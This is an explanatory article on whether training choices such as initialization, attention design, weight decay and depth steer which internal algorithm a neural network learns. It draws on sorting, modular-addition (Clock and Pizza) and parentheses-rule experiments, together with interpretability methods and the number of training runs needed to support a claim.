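# Can training choices steer which internal algorithm a model learns?

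## Why equal performance leaves the algorithm undecided

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, someone supplies examples with the right answers and chooses a loss, a formula that turns the network's errors into a single number. Gradient descent then changes the weights a little at a time, in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest. Nobody specifies the network's algorithm, or mechanism, which is the set of intermediate quantities it computes and the way it combines them to reach its answers. Researchers have to work that out after training.

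Many tasks have more than one algorithm that solves them. Researchers have found networks that learned from the same data and score equally well on it but compute their answers differently. Sometimes the networks differed only in their seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights, the order of the examples, or both. Can the people who train a network choose which algorithm it learns? Their choices include the starting weights, penalties added to the loss, the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), the data and the architecture. Many of the experiments use transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of items, such as words or numbers, in layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position collects information from other positions, and then a step that processes each position by itself.

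A good fit to the data never settles which function a model has learned. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that countless functions match any finite set of examples perfectly and disagree on everything else. Large networks can represent many of these functions. In a 2017 experiment that they recount, Zhang and colleagues gave the pictures in a standard image dataset random labels, and ordinary networks fitted them almost perfectly. The same networks could in principle fit the true labels and then fail on every new picture. Low training loss can't explain why they don't, because the loss would be just as low if they did.

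### Two kinds of tie

Suppose a network has to decide whether a list of ten whole numbers, each from 1 to 10, contains all ten values. It could sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, 3 and so on. It could also look for duplicates, because ten such numbers with no duplicates must include every value. Both methods give the same answer on every possible list. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built six such procedures into transformers by hand, four that sort and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks scored 96% or better.

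Sorting and counting give the same output on every input and differ only in how they compute it. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar distinction, which *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) restates. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture.

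If two mechanisms produce the same outputs, testing a model from outside cannot show which one it uses. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Same behavior, different mechanism* for two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one a plain chain, whose outputs have the same probabilities at the moment of response. Setting inputs and reading outputs at that moment gives no evidence about which network is being tested, however many trials are run. Also recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds in about four trials.

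Ordinary training produces internal differences too. He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks (networks with feedback) to track whether a sequence so far contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the activity of chosen units with activity from a different input, to see which units carried the answer. Ten networks needed only two units to carry it, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

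Some internal differences between networks are plainly too shallow to count as different algorithms, and spreading a calculation over three units instead of two may be one of them. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks that multiply the input by one matrix, W1, and the result by another, W2. Replacing W1 with Q·W1 and W2 with W2·Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden values between the two steps but leaves the output exactly the same. Renumbering the neurons is a special case of this. The choice of Q gives so much freedom that Braun, Grant and Saxe could arrange the hidden values of a set of items in the shape of an elephant. Any claim that two networks use different algorithms therefore has to specify a level of description. At the level Sun and Toneva chose, their similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 among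 the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

The algorithm a network learns can matter even when the outputs are the same. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour, so a single picture of a skull shows a network's entire behaviour. One network has an internal representation of the skull's left–right symmetry, whereas conventional gradient training usually produces separate, entangled pathways for the two halves. The networks produce matching pictures, but small changes to their weights alter those pictures in different ways.

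The other kind of tie is a generalization tie, in which two rules agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, for instance, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers on strings of parentheses for which a counting rule and a nesting rule give identical labels. Testing a network on held-out examples, the usual check, does not show which rule it learned if those examples are in-distribution, meaning from the same source as the training data. Inputs of a kind that training left out, called out-of-distribution inputs, can separate the rules.

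D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that such ties are common in practice. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. They retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, making arbitrary changes such as using a new random seed. The retrained models had similar held-out scores, but their scores varied on stress tests, which each probe one property of a model, such as its resistance to image noise.

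Behaviour can settle a generalization tie if someone knows which inputs the rules handle differently. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers. Some of the networks sort with the first attention step alone and others use both, and all reach 100% accuracy. Only those that use both still work on much longer lists. The others also fail at the training length on lists of consecutive integers, but random sampling almost never produces such lists, so a random held-out test misses the failure. Examining the networks' internals can distinguish the two groups without such inputs, and it is the only way to settle a mechanism tie.

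### A worked example

The smallest possible case has two weights and one training example. The network multiplies its first input by w1 and its second by w2 and adds the results. The example has inputs (1, 2) and the right answer 5, so the loss is zero whenever

w1 + 2·w2 = 5.

The solutions form a line, and every point on it fits the data equally well. If r is the error, w1 + 2·w2 − 5, and the loss is ½·r², then the gradient is (r, 2r). Each step of gradient descent therefore subtracts a multiple of (1, 2) from the weights, so they can only move along that direction from where they start.

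Training that starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1 moves the weights to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75). The error halves at each step, and the weights approach (1, 2). If training starts at (3, 0) instead, every point on the path has the form (3 + t, 2t). Putting that into the equation gives 3 + 5t = 5, so t = 0.4 and the weights approach (3.4, 0.8).

The direction (1, 2) is perpendicular to the line of solutions, so each run ends at the solution nearest its starting point. The same holds for any linear regression with more weights than data points. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that gradient descent cannot move the weights in directions perpendicular to the data, so training leaves their components in those directions unchanged. If the weights start at zero, those components stay zero, and training leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights,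 which here is 1 + 4 = 5. Zhao (2026) gives the proof in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

Someone might prefer the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Between the two axes, w1 equals 5 − 2·w2, so the sum is 5 − w2 and falls as w2 grows. It reaches 2.5 at the point (0, 2.5). Beyond that point w1 turns negative and the sum rises again. A unit of weight on the second input contributes twice as much to the answer as a unit on the first, so the solution with the smallest sum puts all its weight on the second input and doesn't use the first.

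| How the solution arises | Weights | Output for (1, 2) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 5 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | (0, 2.5) | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

This is a generalization tie, and one test with the input (1, 0) breaks it. But if every available input were a multiple of (1, 2), all three solutions would score perfectly on all held-out data.

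Inductive bias is everything other than the training data that makes one fitting solution more likely than another. The definition goes back to Tom Mitchell, whom Gordon and Desjardins quote as calling bias "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. An inductive bias can rule solutions out, as an architecture without the first weight does, or it can favor some solutions while leaving all of them possible, which *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls a soft inductive bias. In the example, the starting point, the update rule and the preference for small absolute weights are all inductive biases.

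Implicit bias comes from the optimization procedure rather than an explicit penalty. The run that ended at (1, 2) had no penalty on the sum of squared weights, but adding one and shrinking its strength toward zero would have led to the same point.

Zhao shows that gradient descent can find the solution (0, 2.5) without a penalty on absolute weights. The method is to write each weight as the square of another number and train those numbers instead. Each weight then grows in proportion to its current size, and the second grows at twice the relative rate of the first, so its lead compounds. If both weights start at 0.01 and the steps are very small, training ends near (0.16, 2.42). If they start at 0.0001, it ends near (0.02, 2.49).

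Which solution is simplest depends on how simplicity is measured, so "a preference for the simplest solution" does not adequately summarize these results. Measured by squared weights, the simplest solution is (1, 2), and by absolute weights it is (0, 2.5). Units matter too. If the second input is measured in a unit twice as large, the example becomes (1, 1), and gradient descent from zero ends at a solution that is (2.5, 1.25) in the old units. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the general objection that the simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that connects it to success on new data. The sorting networks support this objection. The more elaborate two-layer solution works better on long lists, but Gatmiry and colleagues found the reverse for the related task of finding the smallest number in a list.

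### What counts as steering

Steering means changing a training choice so that networks learn a named algorithm more often than they did before. Moving the starting point from (0, 0) to (3, 0) does this in the two-weight example, with certainty. Real training is partly random, so there the claim concerns rates, and it needs to meet four conditions:

1. The researchers name the candidate algorithms in advance.
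2. The networks under comparison perform equally well on the training task.
3. The shift exceeds what the base rate explains. The base rate is the share of runs that learn the algorithm when only the seed changes.
4. The researchers identify the algorithm by a test that does not depend on the choice they are testing.

If researchers don't name the candidate algorithms in advance, they can count any difference they find later as a success. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from the form of generalization they want and work back to the training data that should produce it, so they have to state their target. If the networks perform unequally, the change may merely have trained some of them better than others.

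The last condition is the easiest to break. If someone penalizes absolute weights during training, it is circular to cite their small sum as proof that the network ignores its first input. The network's output for (1, 0) is real evidence, but one test may not be enough. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation for some very small networks and found that several different algorithms could pass the same causal checks on a single network.

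The sorting experiment meets the conditions well. Gatmiry and colleagues found that 26 of 100 seeds gave the two-layer algorithm when both layers started with the same typical weight size, 0.01. When they raised the second layer's starting size to 0.013, all 100 did. When they instead raised the first layer's to 0.012, none did. They identified the algorithm by removing the second attention step from the finished network, which either left accuracy intact or destroyed it. Performance on longer lists largely agreed. This separate check is useful because removing a layer with larger starting weights might hurt accuracy more, whatever the algorithm. The number of runs also matters, because at a base rate of 26%, five runs of the unchanged recipe would give a two-layer majority about one time in nine by chance.

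The most immediate reason to want control over which algorithm a model learns is reliability. If equally accurate models behave differently in use, a developer would rather pick the one that behaves well than leave the choice to chance. D'Amour and colleagues found signs that inductive biases can be improved without lowering held-out accuracy. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should design optimizers for the kind of solution they produce, whereas the field has mostly judged them by speed.

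Others hope for networks that people can understand. An algorithm with a short description is easier to check, and Sun and Toneva note that if a small model and a large one share the algorithm, an analysis of the small one can apply to both.

Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, is another reason to steer which algorithm a model learns. He and colleagues mention audits that look for a hidden mechanism behind benign behaviour, where good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that the mechanism is benign too. The aim of steering would be to make the hidden mechanism less likely to form. Someone would also have to specify the benign mechanism and recognise it in a trained model, which is much harder for a language model than for a network that sorts 16 numbers.

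## Telling which algorithm a network has learned, with modular addition as the test case

To show that training choices steered a network toward an algorithm, researchers need a way to recognise that algorithm in the trained network. Testing inputs on which the candidate algorithms disagree can settle a generalization tie, but in a mechanism tie the candidates agree on every input, so researchers have to examine the computation itself. Many have done this with addition modulo 59. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 58, and the right answer is their sum, minus 59 if the sum is 59 or more, so 50 + 20 gives 11. There are only 3,481 possible pairs, and networks that get all of them right can't be told apart by their answers. The task first drew attention because of grokking, in which a network starts to perform well on held-out data only late in training.

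### Reading and changing the inside of a network

A network's activations are the numbers its neurons produce for a given input. A linear probe is a weighted sum of one layer's activations, with the weights fitted to predict some quantity, such as an intermediate result that a candidate algorithm would need. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the layer holds that information, though later layers may not use it.

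A feature can also matter more to a network's answers than its share of the variance in the activations suggests. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to answer two questions about a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question asked for the value of one particular entry, and the hard one asked whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks answered both perfectly on held-out strings. A follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, reports that in the last layer before the answers, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard feature only around 5%. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which the activations varied most (the top two principal components), answers to the easy question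 stayed perfect and answers to the hard one fell to chance. Yet shifting the full activations along either feature's direction flipped that feature's answer for every string and left the other answer unchanged. Training on the hard question before the easy one narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it.

Scores that compare the activations of two networks have the same bias. In the 2025 follow-up, networks trained only on hard questions scored as less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier questions. In that paper, a pattern of activity counts as a representation only if researchers can reliably decode the information from it and changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way.

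To check the second condition, researchers overwrite activations during a run and observe how the output changes. The result can depend heavily on the replacement values. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) distinguishes zeros (zero ablation), each neuron's average over other inputs (mean ablation), its values on a different input (resampling), and its values on an input chosen for the purpose (activation patching). Yavuz gave a small language model questions about capital cities with two possible answers and selected twelve influential neurons. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations hardly varied between questions, so the experiment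 gave no evidence that they carried information about particular cities.

Patching from a chosen input can give more specific evidence. Yavuz also tested three language models on questions with a hidden middle step, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying the values of twelve neurons from a run on the first step alone shifted the preferred answer from Paris to France. This worked on 28 of 32 questions, while patching random neurons never worked. Copying values from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer, so part of the effect was just disruption.

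The same operation can test a whole algorithm. The experimenter takes an intermediate result that the candidate algorithm computes, copies the activations thought to carry it from one run into another, and checks whether the network's output matches what the algorithm would give with the swapped value. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the two match.

A signature is a measurable pattern that one candidate algorithm should produce and another should not. Researchers derive it beforehand from the candidates' formulas. This takes thought, but a computer can then check for the signature in hundreds of networks. Researchers have also used attention patterns to predict which rule a network will apply to parentheses, and have derived signatures for tasks that involve tracking a changing state.

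### The Clock and the Pizza

The best-known signatures come from *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), in which Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 80% of the pairs modulo 59 and compared two networks in detail. Model B has ordinary attention, with weights that depend on the input. Model A has constant attention weights, so its attention step only adds up information from the two positions.

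Each number enters the network as an embedding, a list of values that training adjusts. In both models, the embeddings form circles when projected onto suitable planes. On a circle with frequency k, the number a is at angle wa, where w = 2πk/59, so its coordinates are (cos wa, sin wa). The network gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest logit.

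The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. It does so by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then compares the resulting point with the position of each candidate answer, which gives the logit

Q(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

The logit is highest when c is the right answer. Attention makes the multiplication possible because it multiplies information from one position by a weight that can depend on another.

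The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two embeddings instead. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of that line depends only on a + b. The answers therefore divide the disc into pairs of opposite slices, hence the name. To find the slice, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, and for that it needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for a network to compute with ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The logit is

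Q(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 10 + 3 = 1, and with k = 1 each hour is 30°. The number 10 sits at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 sits at 90°, at (0, 1). The Clock's two products give (0.87, 0.5), which is the point at 30°, the position of 1. The right answer gets a logit of 1, and its neighbours, 0 and 2, each get 0.87.

The Pizza's midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15° and only 0.26 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1, but its logit is 0.26 and those of the neighbouring hours are 0.22. The approximation with absolute values gives a doubled angle of about 27° instead of 30°, which is still closest to hour 1.

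The Pizza's logits shrink as the two numbers move toward opposite sides of the circle:

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock logit for the right answer | Pizza logit for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 = 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, so every answer gets a logit of zero and the Pizza algorithm cannot determine the answer. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but some are nearly opposite. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from Model A, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%, while Model B kept 100% accuracy.

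### Two signatures

The first signature, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. For a triple (a, b, c), the researchers compute the gradients of the logit Q(c) with respect to the embeddings of a and b, then take the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. They average this over 100 random triples. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the gradients are identical and the cosine is 1. In the Clock, the gradient for a depends on b and vice versa, and the formula gives a cosine of cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs.

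Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of the correct answers. The researchers group the pairs by the difference a − b, find the standard deviation of those logits within each group, average over the groups, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. In the pure Pizza algorithm, the difference determines the logit, so the result is 0. A value near 1 means that the difference explains little of the variation in the logit.

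| Measure | Pure Pizza | Pure Clock | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 100% | 0% | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | Undefined (typically 0.4 to 1 in real networks) | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Distance irrelevance is undefined for the Clock's formula because the formula gives every correct answer the same logit, so there is no variation to divide up. The high values that Zhong and colleagues associate with the Clock therefore come from imperfections in real networks. When this measure conflicts with gradient symmetricity, the researchers treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding evidence for a Pizza and high gradient symmetricity as ruling out a Clock.

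Model A fits the Pizza algorithm well. With one circle isolated at a time, the Pizza formula explains about 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula explains about 75%. But Model B's gradient symmetricity is a third of the way from a pure Clock to a pure Pizza.

### Moving networks from one to the other

To see what selects between the two, Zhong and colleagues blended constant and ordinary attention. If M is the usual table of attention weights and J is a table of ones, the blended version is

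M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where α, the attention rate, runs from 0 (Model A's design) to 1 (Model B's). They trained many networks with random attention rates, first at a fixed width of 128 and then at widths from 32 to 512. Width here is the number of values the network carries at each position. Networks with a low attention rate mostly had the Pizza's signatures and networks with a high rate mostly had the Clock's, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to cross over. The researchers' explanation is that extra width makes the linear layers more capable and does less for attention, whose weights remain single numbers.

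The attention rate affects how likely a network is to learn each algorithm, but it does not determine which one the network learns. After several attempts at width 1,024 with fully ordinary attention, the researchers obtained a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%, which make it a Pizza on both measures. Networks near the boundary may be hybrids that use some circles for one algorithm and some for the other.

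One limit on what the experiment shows about steering is that gradient symmetricity depends on the attention rate, the choice being tested. At an attention rate of zero, the rest of the network receives the two embeddings as a sum, apart from a side path that carries the second one forward unchanged. This design by itself makes the gradients more similar, whatever the network learns.

The experiment also leaves out most of the networks. It compares only runs that reached 100% validation accuracy and had circular embeddings. Among the accurate runs, 34.31% of one-layer networks had circular embeddings, as did 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. The cutoff was strict and required the first four principal components to match pure waves at 99.5%. Some excluded networks may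 therefore have used a slightly imperfect version of Clock or Pizza. The experiment shows how the attention rate divides about a third of the accurate one-layer networks between the two algorithms, but gives much less evidence about the rest.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks implement one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

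Because 59 is prime, a network can't divide it by smaller factors, but it can use circles to do a rougher version of the same job. Model A's three circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44, so neighbours on them differ by 7, 20 and 4. A neuron tuned to the answer 30 on the first circle raises the logit of 30 most, followed by 23 and 37. On the second circle the next largest increases go to 10 and 50, and on the third to 26 and 34. Only 30 gets the largest increase on all three. McCracken and colleagues call a run of neighbours on a circle an approximate coset, and they prove that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer from the rest.

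McCracken and colleagues looked for this plan in networks with one to four layers, without attention and with Zhong and colleagues' two kinds of attention. In the networks without attention, they could replace every neuron with a fitted sum of waves and keep 100% accuracy. In transformers, the fit needed an additional kind of wave after the first layer. This result is compatible with the Clock and the Pizza being two implementations of the plan. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two versions of a search program that store their data differently.

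In December 2025 several of the same researchers went further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both kinds of attention lead to equivalent internal representations and that the Clock does not arise naturally. Their argument starts from the simple neuron, whose value before the ReLU is

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂).

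Here φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed shifts that belong to the neuron. If they are equal, the formula expands to

(cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ.

No matter how many such neurons share a frequency, their values depend on the input only through the two sums in brackets. These sums are the coordinates of the two embeddings added together, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint, and the possible points fill a disc. If the two shifts vary independently, the neurons' values depend on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together flattens the torus into the disc, so the researchers regard both as members of one family.

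The theorem assumes that all the neurons in a group are simple and share a frequency, and that the two shifts have the same probability distribution, which covers a continuous range of values. Equal distributions are plausible because a + b equals b + a. Assuming simple neurons already rules out the Clock, because a simple neuron has no term that multiplies a function of a by a function of b. The case against the Clock therefore depends on whether trained neurons are simple.

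Much of the evidence suggests that Pizza and Clock networks are alike, at least in the first layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Pizza and Clock networks and examined a group of neurons with a shared frequency in each. In both networks, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. In hundreds of newly trained networks, neurons under either kind of attention tended to respond most strongly when a and b were equal or close together on the circle, as equal shifts for a and b imply. In networks that place the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, four principal components each explained about 25% of the variance, and the points formed a torus.

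He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, likewise found a single frequency in each of the 512 neurons of a network that adds numbers modulo 23. Each neuron's contribution to the answer is noisy, but the neurons' phase shifts are spread evenly around the circle, so the noise largely cancels. Because the network has no attention and adds the embeddings by design, it could hardly have learned the Clock algorithm. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a neuron trained alone on the task need not settle on one frequency, and McCracken and colleagues found secondary frequencies in narrow networks, though these frequencies faded as width increased.

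Part of Zhong and colleagues' original claim holds up. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed gradient symmetricity over every triple and still found what they class as a very strong difference between the two kinds of attention, although individual networks overlap. The difference in distance irrelevance was moderate. They also found that a few first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention carry a wave in a + b, the kind of term the Clock needs. They conclude that attention acts as a weak source of multiplication. This extra term could still matter even though the disc accounts for 99% of the variance, because Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature also took up little variance. Removing the term and measuring accuracy would be a better test. The new networks also used different learning rates and weight penalties for the two kinds of attention, so the differences between them may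 not be due to attention alone.

Changing the attention rate reliably changes something about the computation, but the evidence no longer supports a clean switch between two unrelated algorithms. Whether the networks differ depends on the level of description. They all give the same answers, and all can be described as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The two kinds of attention produce first-layer activations with the same shape, which differs from the shape in networks that concatenate the embeddings. The two kinds of attention differ in their gradients, and sometimes in whether a neuron multiplies information from the two inputs.

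### Several explanations for one network

Even at a fixed level of description, one network can support many explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each compute XOR perfectly alone. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 different ways. They also searched the network for two candidate algorithms and found both. In total, 159 placements of these algorithms in the network had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

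Increasing the size of each hidden layer from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates. Selecting the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Pre-trained language models show similar ambiguity. In Yavuz's patching experiment, two non-overlapping subsets of the twelve neurons could each shift the preferred answer on 17 of the 28 questions where the full set did. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) kept the model fixed and varied the analysis. It examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Mahale ran thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published tools. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and the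 conclusions drawn from them disagreed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common conclusion was that the behaviour arises in the early layers, and the next most common was that it arises in the late layers. The circuits were still informative, because the disagreement among circuits of equal size was 27%, compared with 42% for random ones.

A further weakness of interchange tests is that their results depend on how a network's activations are translated into an algorithm's variables. Most studies allow only linear translations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation can take any form. With flexible translations, even language models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on the two-names task. Allowing only linear translations avoids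 this result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which other researchers dispute.

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts a network's behaviour and lets people control it. Steering experiments can often work with even less, since they may need to detect only one property. But some networks have to fail the test for that property. An untrained network should fail it, and so should a network built to use the rival algorithm. Gatmiry and colleagues tested their sorting networks by removing an attention step, and one of the two groups failed.

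## How much the algorithm varies between runs trained alike

Suppose someone trains a network and finds algorithm A, then changes the optimizer, trains again and finds algorithm B. If 30% of runs with the old optimizer also learn B and the rest learn A, two runs with that optimizer will learn different algorithms 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The experiment is then very weak evidence that the optimizer made the difference. Showing that it did requires knowing how often each algorithm appears under the old optimizer, which takes many runs to estimate.

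### How many runs a claim needs

If a share p of runs learns an algorithm, the share observed in n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When researchers compare two recipes with n runs each, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n].

They usually count a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance about one time in twenty. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. For a shift from 30% to 50%, this gives

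n = 2.8² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5)/0.2² ≈ 90,

so the experiment needs about 90 runs of each recipe. A shift from 30% to 40% needs about 350 of each, and a shift to 70% only about 21. With 15 runs of each recipe, researchers would miss the shift from 30% to 50% about four times in five.

In the sorting experiment of Gatmiry and colleagues, the base rate was 26% across 100 seeds, with an uncertainty range of about 18% to 35%. Changing the starting weights moved the rate to 0% or 100%, far outside that range. But the base rate is specific to one training recipe. When the numbers in the lists ran only up to 64, nearly all seeds produced the one-layer algorithm, and when they ran up to 512, most produced the two-layer one.

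### Two rules for parentheses

The parentheses task of Li and colleagues shows how much can vary between runs, and how other training choices change that variation. The networks read a string of up to 40 parentheses and label it true or false. Two rules fit the training data:

- Equal-Count labels a string true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- Nested also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones.

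The rules give different labels to `())(`. Counting up for each opening parenthesis and down for each closing one gives 1, 0, −1, 0. The count ends at zero, so Equal-Count labels the string true, but it drops below zero at the third symbol, so Nested labels it false.

Half the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither. Li and colleagues ran the out-of-distribution test on 1,000 strings that satisfy Equal-Count but not Nested. A network's score is the share of these strings it labels false, so a network that follows Nested scores 100% and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0%.

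| String | Equal-Count | Nested | First symbol is "(" | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Yes | Yes |
| `((()` | False | False | Yes | Yes |
| `))()` | False | False | No | Yes |
| `())(` | True | False | Yes | No |
| `)(()` | True | False | No | No |

They trained transformers with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads (attention operations that run side by side) per layer. They set weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero at each training step, to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each of these 18 settings, they combined five initialization seeds with three shuffles of the data, giving 15 runs per setting and 270 in all. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary held-out strings.

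On the test strings, the networks formed three clusters. Two correspond to Nested and Equal-Count. The 18 networks in the third, unexpected cluster label a test string true if it starts with an opening parenthesis, a heuristic that Li and colleagues call First-Symbol. These networks can't be using it on ordinary strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. The researchers suspect that First-Symbol is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar data. Many one-layer networks that ended with Equal-Count seem to have used First-Symbol earlier in training.

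Depth had a large effect, while the number of heads had no detectable one. Each row below covers 90 networks:

| Layers | Exactly 0% (Equal-Count) | First-Symbol | At least 90% (close to Nested) | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 72 |

Weight decay also affected which rule the networks learned, but the effect depended on depth. Among one-layer networks, 18 of the 30 trained without weight decay followed First-Symbol, while all 60 trained with it followed Equal-Count, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Weight decay also favoured Equal-Count in three-layer networks, but it favoured Nested in two-layer networks.

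Within a setting, the initialization seed and the data shuffle mattered about equally, and changing just one could move a network's score by more than 90 percentage points. Seeds also affect which algorithm networks learn for tracking a changing state.

### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each network's rule without using the test strings. The network gives its answer at a marker after the last parenthesis, so they examined which positions the heads attend to from there. They call a position a violation if the count up to that point is below zero, like the third symbol of `())(`. Some heads give violations more attention than all other positions, or less than all of them. They flagged every network with a head that did this on at least 80% of the ordinary strings containing both kinds of position.

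Of the flagged networks with two or three layers, 96% leaned toward Nested, meaning they scored above 50% on the test strings. The flag caught 68% of the networks that leaned this way. Depth, width and weight decay predict the rule even better if the predictor was fitted to networks trained with the same settings. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, they do barely better than guessing, ranking a random Nested network above a random other network 54% of the time, compared with 73% for the attention heads.

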